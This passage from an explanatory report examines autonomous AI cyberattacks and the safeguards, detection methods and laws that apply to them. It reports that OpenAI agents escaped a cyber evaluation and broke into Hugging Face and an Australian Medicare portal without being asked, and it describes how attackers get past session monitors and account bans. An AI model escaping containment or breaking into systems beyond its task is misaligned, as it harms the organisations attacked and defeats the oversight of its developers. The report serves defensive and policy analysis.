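OpenAI agents also broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, although no attacker had told them to. In July, one of the company's models escaped from a cyber evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Otto notes that the breach did not appear to be aimed at specific targets. In June, an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of this until September, according to a November article in Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

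These agents were more independent than any of the criminals' systems in one respect. In all four criminal cases, a person wanted a break-in to happen. OpenAI's staff had given their agents work to do, but nobody asked for or approved the break-ins at Hugging Face and Medicare.

These incidents matter for misuse because they show what agents can do outside a laboratory. The AI Security Institute's networks were simulated, but Hugging Face and Medicare were working organisations whose staff had not agreed to a test. If an agent can get into such organisations' systems without being asked, a criminal might be able to do the same by giving a similar agent only a goal.

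But these incidents are poor evidence of how often an agent would succeed. OpenAI runs so many agents that even very rare behaviour will sometimes occur. If one run in 100,000 led to a break-in, a company with a million runs would expect about ten, while a criminal with 100 runs would probably see none. A criminal would ask the agent to attack, which should raise the rate a great deal, but we can't tell from the incidents by how much. The incidents also involved OpenAI's own models and computing power, which a criminal may not be able to match.

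Both incidents were malfunctions rather than misuse, because nobody intended the harm. The two need different safeguards, since banning criminals' accounts would not have stopped a company's own agent during a test, and an attacker who runs a model on a private server is unaffected by better containment inside OpenAI. A victim may be unable to tell a malfunction from misuse at first, because an agent that has escaped from a test can leave the same traces in a network as one sent by a criminal. Counts of autonomous attacks based only on victims' records may therefore include accidents.

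## What autonomy changes for safeguards, defenders and the law

Most protections against AI-assisted hacking don't rely on the attacker being present. A company that hosts a model can refuse an agent's request whether or not anyone is watching the agent, and a login system that resists a supervised agent will usually resist an unsupervised one. Requiring human approval before each step never restrained attackers because, as Happe and colleagues point out, they can approve their own attacks. Removing the person mainly weakens protections that take time, such as closing accounts and responding to alarms. California's AI safety statute also treats an unsupervised cyberattack differently from one that a person directs.

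### What a developer can see

The simplest safeguard checks each request before the model answers it. This works best when a request is plainly harmful by itself. According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic automatically blocks some requests on its most capable models, including those for ransomware development and mass data theft.

Many steps of an intrusion look ordinary in isolation, because administrators also list the accounts on a network, check whether a password works and copy databases every day. Whether these actions are harmful depends on whose network it is and what happens next, and a single request may reveal neither. GTG-1002's scaffold split each intrusion into small technical jobs, so one agent's request showed little of the whole operation.

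A monitor that reads the whole session can judge an agent's actions as a sequence. An agent that surveys a company's network and looks for a way in could be working for a tester with permission. If it then sorts the company's databases by their value to a foreign government, authorized testing becomes a much less likely explanation. Guru and colleagues say Anthropic is developing signals for this kind of misuse, including long autonomous runs and an agent's own decisions to change direction.

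Autonomy can give a developer more data for detecting misuse. When an attacker asks a chatbot for advice and does the work elsewhere, the developer sees only the questions. When a hosted model carries out the attack, most of its commands and their results pass through the developer's servers. But the attacker writes fewer messages, so the developer has less direct evidence of what the attacker wants and has to infer it from what the agent does.

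Attacks are also rare compared with ordinary use, which makes false alarms a serious problem. Suppose 100 sessions in a million are malicious, and a monitor catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag 90 malicious sessions and about 10,000 innocent ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. A developer that banned everyone it flagged would lose a lot of customers. In December 2025, OpenAI described a more graduated approach, in which the company may block an answer, send the request to a less capable model or refer the case for enforcement. Enforcement combines automated and human review and considers how severe the behaviour is and whether the user has done it before.

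Verifying security professionals reduces false alarms, because many of the innocent people who trigger a monitor are paid to find flaws. If 8,000 of the 10,000 in the example proved who they were and the developer handled them separately, about one in 23 of the remaining flags would be correct. Anthropic sends higher-risk requests that could serve attack or defence through its Cyber Verification Program. OpenAI announced a plan for "trusted access", which would give approved defenders tiered access to stronger abilities.

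Verification establishes who somebody is, but a genuine professional can still attack a network without permission, and a criminal who steals a verified account gets its privileges. Developers therefore still need to monitor verified users, probably with different rules.

### Evidence that these safeguards work

Much of the published evidence comes from cases in which the safeguards at first failed. GTG-1002 had already broken into several organisations when Anthropic began banning its accounts, and the investigation took ten days. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates completed one theft in about 34 hours. A ban can cut short a spying operation that would have lasted months, but it often comes too late to stop a theft that takes two days.

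Google did better against suspected Chinese spies who were designing an autonomous system with its Gemini model, since it disabled their accounts while they were still building it. Anthropic also reported finding no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, which is encouraging. The safeguards on those models may have deterred or stopped attackers, but attackers may also have lacked easy access, or Anthropic may have missed them.

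Developers cannot count the misuse they fail to notice, so a better test is to hire people to attack the safeguards and publish how often they succeed. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was working with outside experts who would try to bypass all of its defences, as a determined attacker would, but it did not include results in its announcement. It also conceded that no system can guarantee complete prevention without "severely impacting defensive uses".

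Bans also apply to an account, and the person behind it can often get another. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) partly attributes the low cost of recent attacks to illegal resellers of access to AI models, according to Martin. If a developer bans one of a reseller's accounts, the reseller's customers may be able to continue through another, and the developer may not know who they are.

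Some attackers divide the work between models from different companies. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) cite a compromise of Mexican government bodies and water utilities, discovered in February 2026, in which the attackers paired OpenAI's models with Anthropic's. exploit_agent, the system behind Google's "first" fully automated attack, combined leading commercial models with models the attackers ran themselves, according to Otto. Each company then sees only part of the attack, so even a good session monitor can miss it unless companies compare what they have seen. Anthropic says it regularly shares technical indicators with partners in industry and government.

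### Models that anyone can download

These safeguards largely disappear when an attacker runs an open-weight model privately. No requests reach the developer, so it can't monitor sessions, close accounts or check users' identities. Before releasing the model, the developer can train it to refuse harmful requests, but a skilled user can retrain it to comply.

Until recently this mattered less, because autonomous hacking required the strongest hosted models. Happe and colleagues cite newer research in which small models get competitive results, and the NCSC names "cheap, capable open models" as another reason for the low cost of attacks. On some tests, an open-weight model took about four months to match a leading closed one. If that gap is typical, restricting a hosted model mostly delays attackers, and the value of the delay depends on how many flaws defenders fix before a comparable open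 model appears.

If the attacker rents computers, the cloud company can still close the account, even if it can't see what the model is doing. An attacker who owns the hardware avoids this control too.

| Protection | Attacker steers a hosted model | Hosted model runs unattended | Attacker runs a private model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking single requests | Stops plainly harmful ones | Stops plainly harmful ones | Attacker can remove it |
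| Monitoring sessions | Shows requests and any steps the model takes | Shows more of the attack, less of the person's intent | None |
| Banning accounts | May interrupt the attack | Has less time to interrupt it | None |
| Verifying users | Limits who gets the strongest help | Limits who gets the strongest help | None |
| Securing the target | Works | Works | Works |
| Responding to alarms | Works if people are quick | Needs faster or automatic responses | Depends on how fast the attack is |

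### Fast attacks that leave traces

The noise that Google reported helps defenders only if somebody acts on it in time. CyberInsider describes the credential theft that a criminal built and launched in under six hours. If an attack like that set off an alarm at 2 a.m., staff arriving at 9 a.m. could find out what had happened but couldn't stop it.

Automatic responses would close that gap, but wrongly disconnecting a machine can halt a business. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, has warned that ideas about autonomous defence are too immature to rely on. He expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term. A reasonable compromise is to automate responses that do little harm when they are wrong, such as making a user log in again, and leave drastic ones to a person on call overnight.

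The NCSC also found the new attacks noisy and therefore easy to detect. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) concerns "agentic offensive frameworks", which are ready-made scaffolds. Security professionals designed them to test their own defences, and attackers have adopted them. According to Martin, the NCSC named Artex as the framework currently getting the most attention. Artex was reportedly behind a compromise of the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

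The centre says these frameworks work faster than human attackers, search exhaustively, learn instantly from failures and cost little to run at scale. But it found that the weaknesses they exploited were not new, and said that standard security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. Attackers have therefore gained speed and persistence, but so far this has not made existing defences obsolete.

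Defenders are also most likely to notice and report noisy attacks. Quiet autonomous attacks could be missing from the NCSC's evidence, or their victims could have mistaken them for human ones. The NCSC warns that detection may get harder if developers of future frameworks put more effort into stealth.

### The case for putting detection first

Writing in May 2026 for the think tank that published the forecast of highly autonomous agents, Mittelsteadt and colleagues expected stealth to be a bigger problem. They predicted that agents would vary their behaviour, stay below the levels that trigger alarms and blend in with the legitimate agents that companies run on their own networks. Conventional worms behave the same way on every machine, so one fix or detection rule can stop them everywhere. Defenders lose that advantage against an agent that writes different code for each victim.

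An agent that makes its own decisions may also rarely need to contact its operator. Defenders often catch malware by spotting traffic between an infected machine and the attacker's server, and this is one protection that depends on a person being involved. Malware that gets instructions from a hosted model still produces traffic. In June 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team documented Russian state-sponsored hackers using LAMEHUG, a program that queried a language model for commands while it ran. An agent whose model ran inside the victim's network would not need even that connection, although a capable model is large and hard to hide.

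Mittelsteadt and colleagues divide defence into delaying the spread of dangerous abilities, hardening targets, detecting attacks and disrupting attackers. They want to prioritise detection because responders can't contain an intrusion or shut down an attacker's servers until they have found them. Governments also need detection to learn how common autonomous attacks are, which nobody can currently measure.

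They also argue that modest improvements in detection could sharply reduce attackers' success. In the earlier example of a 32-step attack, an agent with a 1% chance of being detected at each step finishes 72% of the time. Raising that chance to 3% cuts its success rate to 38% (0.97³²). The calculation treats each step as an independent chance to catch the agent, so the gain would be smaller if defenders kept missing it for the same reason.

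One proposal is to set up decoy systems, called honeypots, that attract agents and record how they behave. Employees have no reason to use a decoy, so any access to one is suspicious, and an agent that searches exhaustively is likely to access it. Another proposal is to give legitimate agents digital identities to show when connecting to critical infrastructure. Criminals' agents won't identify themselves honestly, but if most legitimate agents had an identity, agents without one would stand out. Mittelsteadt and colleagues also propose a common format for alerts and an international exchange where AI companies, cloud providers and governments would share what they observe, which would help with attacks split between several companies' models.

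The NCSC's findings suggest that, for many organisations, fixing known flaws is a higher priority than detecting attacks. If attackers mostly use known flaws, fixing the flaws prevents the attack, whereas someone still has to respond in time to an attack that is detected. But fixing flaws is getting harder. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November that major technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in one update, and that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month (Martin). Systems like exploit_agent use each fix as a clue for attacking anyone who hasn't installed it. Detection is most valuable where fixing can't help, for example when the attacker has a zero-day or a stolen password.

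On 1 December, after two OpenAI models had beaten the Zero Energy test network, the NCSC published a stronger warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It advised exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Reducing exposure is particularly useful against fast attacks because it doesn't depend on anyone reacting.

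The centre's November statement that attackers' tools gave them no new capability described attacks that had already happened, mostly with widely available tools. Its December statement about a "step change", a week later, responded to tests of leading models without their usual safeguards, so the two don't conflict. Defenders have time to prepare until the capabilities seen in such tests appear in real attacks, and nobody knows how long that will be.

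### What the shared catalogue leaves out

Security teams describe attacks using the ID numbers in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, says companies also use the catalogue to work out how criminals might misuse their models. But according to Guru and colleagues, as of June 2026 it had no numbers for an agent running the stages of an attack by itself, deciding in real time where to go next, or executing an attack without human intervention.

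All the activity in the study of banned accounts fitted existing entries, but those entries couldn't record who had decided to run the commands. A team that received only a list of GTG-1002's techniques would have no reason to suspect that software had linked them, or that the next stage might follow in minutes.

The gap also prevents governments from using companies' break-in reports to track whether autonomous attacks are increasing. The same break-in can produce identical entries whether the agent was supervised or unattended.

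Adding new entries would only partly solve this. ATT&CK describes what attackers do to computers, which usually leaves evidence in the victim's records. Those records often don't show whether a person approved each step, so investigators might apply a label such as "autonomous" to any attack that seemed fast. A separate field for the degree of autonomy and the evidence for it, with an option for "unknown", would probably be more reliable. Anthropic has said it is discussing changes with MITRE.

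### How California and the EU define the risk

The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers' safety frameworks typically have two kinds of cyber threshold, one for helping people with little expertise and one for carrying out attacks autonomously. California's law covers only the second kind.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk" and to report certain safety incidents. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which the model does one of three things. The first is giving someone expert-level assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, but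 this counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The third is evading the control of its developer or user.

The cyber clause makes sense for a model that nobody is controlling, but it fits misuse badly because it doesn't specify whose oversight counts. If a criminal spent six minutes approving each break-in of a campaign that caused $2 billion in damage, that would be meaningful supervision on a literal reading, and the campaign would fall outside the clause. The same damage by an unattended agent would fall inside it. A court could decide that a six-minute approval isn't meaningful, or that only oversight meant to prevent harm counts, but the Act doesn't define "meaningful" or "oversight".

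Developers can go further than California's Act requires. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. The company published its governance framework to explain how its practices align with the Act and the European Union's Code of Practice.

Developers can voluntarily use the EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code lists cyber offence as one of four major risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Its description of cyber offence includes lowering the barriers for malicious actors and increasing the impact of attacks, for example by automating the search for flaws or scaling up an operation. A case can therefore still fall into this category when a human attacker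 is involved. The Code treats the level of human oversight as a factor that can affect the risk.

| Case, assuming very large harm | California's Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot coaches a novice through a cyberattack | Outside the cyber clause | Cyber offence |
| An agent attacks while a criminal approves steps | Depends on "meaningful" oversight | Cyber offence |
| A criminal launches an agent and leaves | Inside the cyber clause | Cyber offence |
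| A developer's own agent escapes and attacks | Inside the control clause, probably the cyber clause too | Loss of control, perhaps cyber offence too |

The EU's approach is better suited to misuse, because human-steered attacks can do as much damage as autonomous ones. California's wording has the advantage of describing a more specific event, but regulators would still have to find out how closely somebody was watching.

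### When a person only starts the system

Ordinary computer crime law, rather than either of these laws, decides whether the attacker has committed a crime, and for decades it has dealt with programs that run by themselves. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a worm that spread across the early internet and disabled many of the computers it reached. A US appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, holding that prosecutors had to prove he intended to gain unauthorised access, but not that he intended the damage.

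By the same reasoning, a person who tells an agent to break into companies and leaves it to run unattended has the necessary intent, even if the agent chooses the companies. Britain's Computer Misuse Act explicitly provides that the intent to gain unauthorised access need not concern any particular computer, program or data.

Cases are harder to prosecute when the user's instruction is vague. If someone asks an agent to find out all it can about a rival company and the agent breaks into the rival's network, prosecutors would have to show what the user expected. It would help prosecutors to have evidence that similar agents had done this before, or that the user saw a warning and let the agent continue. A user who didn't know a break-in was possible might have committed no crime, though the victim could still sue for negligence.

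Since January 2026, another California law has barred defendants in civil cases who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm or that somebody else was responsible. With agents, several parties could often be responsible, including the company that made the model and whoever built the scaffold.

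Restricting the tools is difficult because defenders use them too. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export-control agreement, added software for breaking into computers to its control list. Researchers and technology companies objected that the rule would hinder routine work, such as reporting a security flaw to a foreign company. According to Happe and colleagues, the United States declined to apply the rule as first written, and negotiators later narrowed it.

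### California's suit against OpenAI

The clearest legal test so far concerns an attack that no person wanted. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face and the company's wider testing practices. The state alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

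Nobody told the agents to attack, so the state's case doesn't depend on an intention to hack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects the idea of a "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped, and assured the public that its testing was strictly controlled. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, which the state presents as evidence of poor monitoring.

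The complaint's first page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not the Transparency Act. That may be because the harm at Hugging Face was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so the state can rely on the difference between what OpenAI said and what it did. The nuisance claim treats unsafe testing as a danger to the public.

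OpenAI had acknowledged in August that its models bypassed the controls isolating them from the internet, and said it was adding stricter isolation and more monitoring. OpenAI and the state also disagree about disclosure. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigations. If the state is right about the 80 incidents, public lists of such malfunctions omit most of them.

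California is seeking court orders to stop the alleged practices, as well as restitution, any profits from those practices, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total only $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). They could be far higher if it counted every customer OpenAI had misled. The orders would probably matter more than the penalties, since they could determine how OpenAI tests its most capable agents.

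The case is at an early stage in San Francisco Superior Court, and the state still has to prove its allegations. Even if the state won on every claim, the main question about misuse would remain open. A developer is in control of the testing environment when it lets its own agents escape, but when a customer misuses an agent, the developer can argue that the customer decided to attack.
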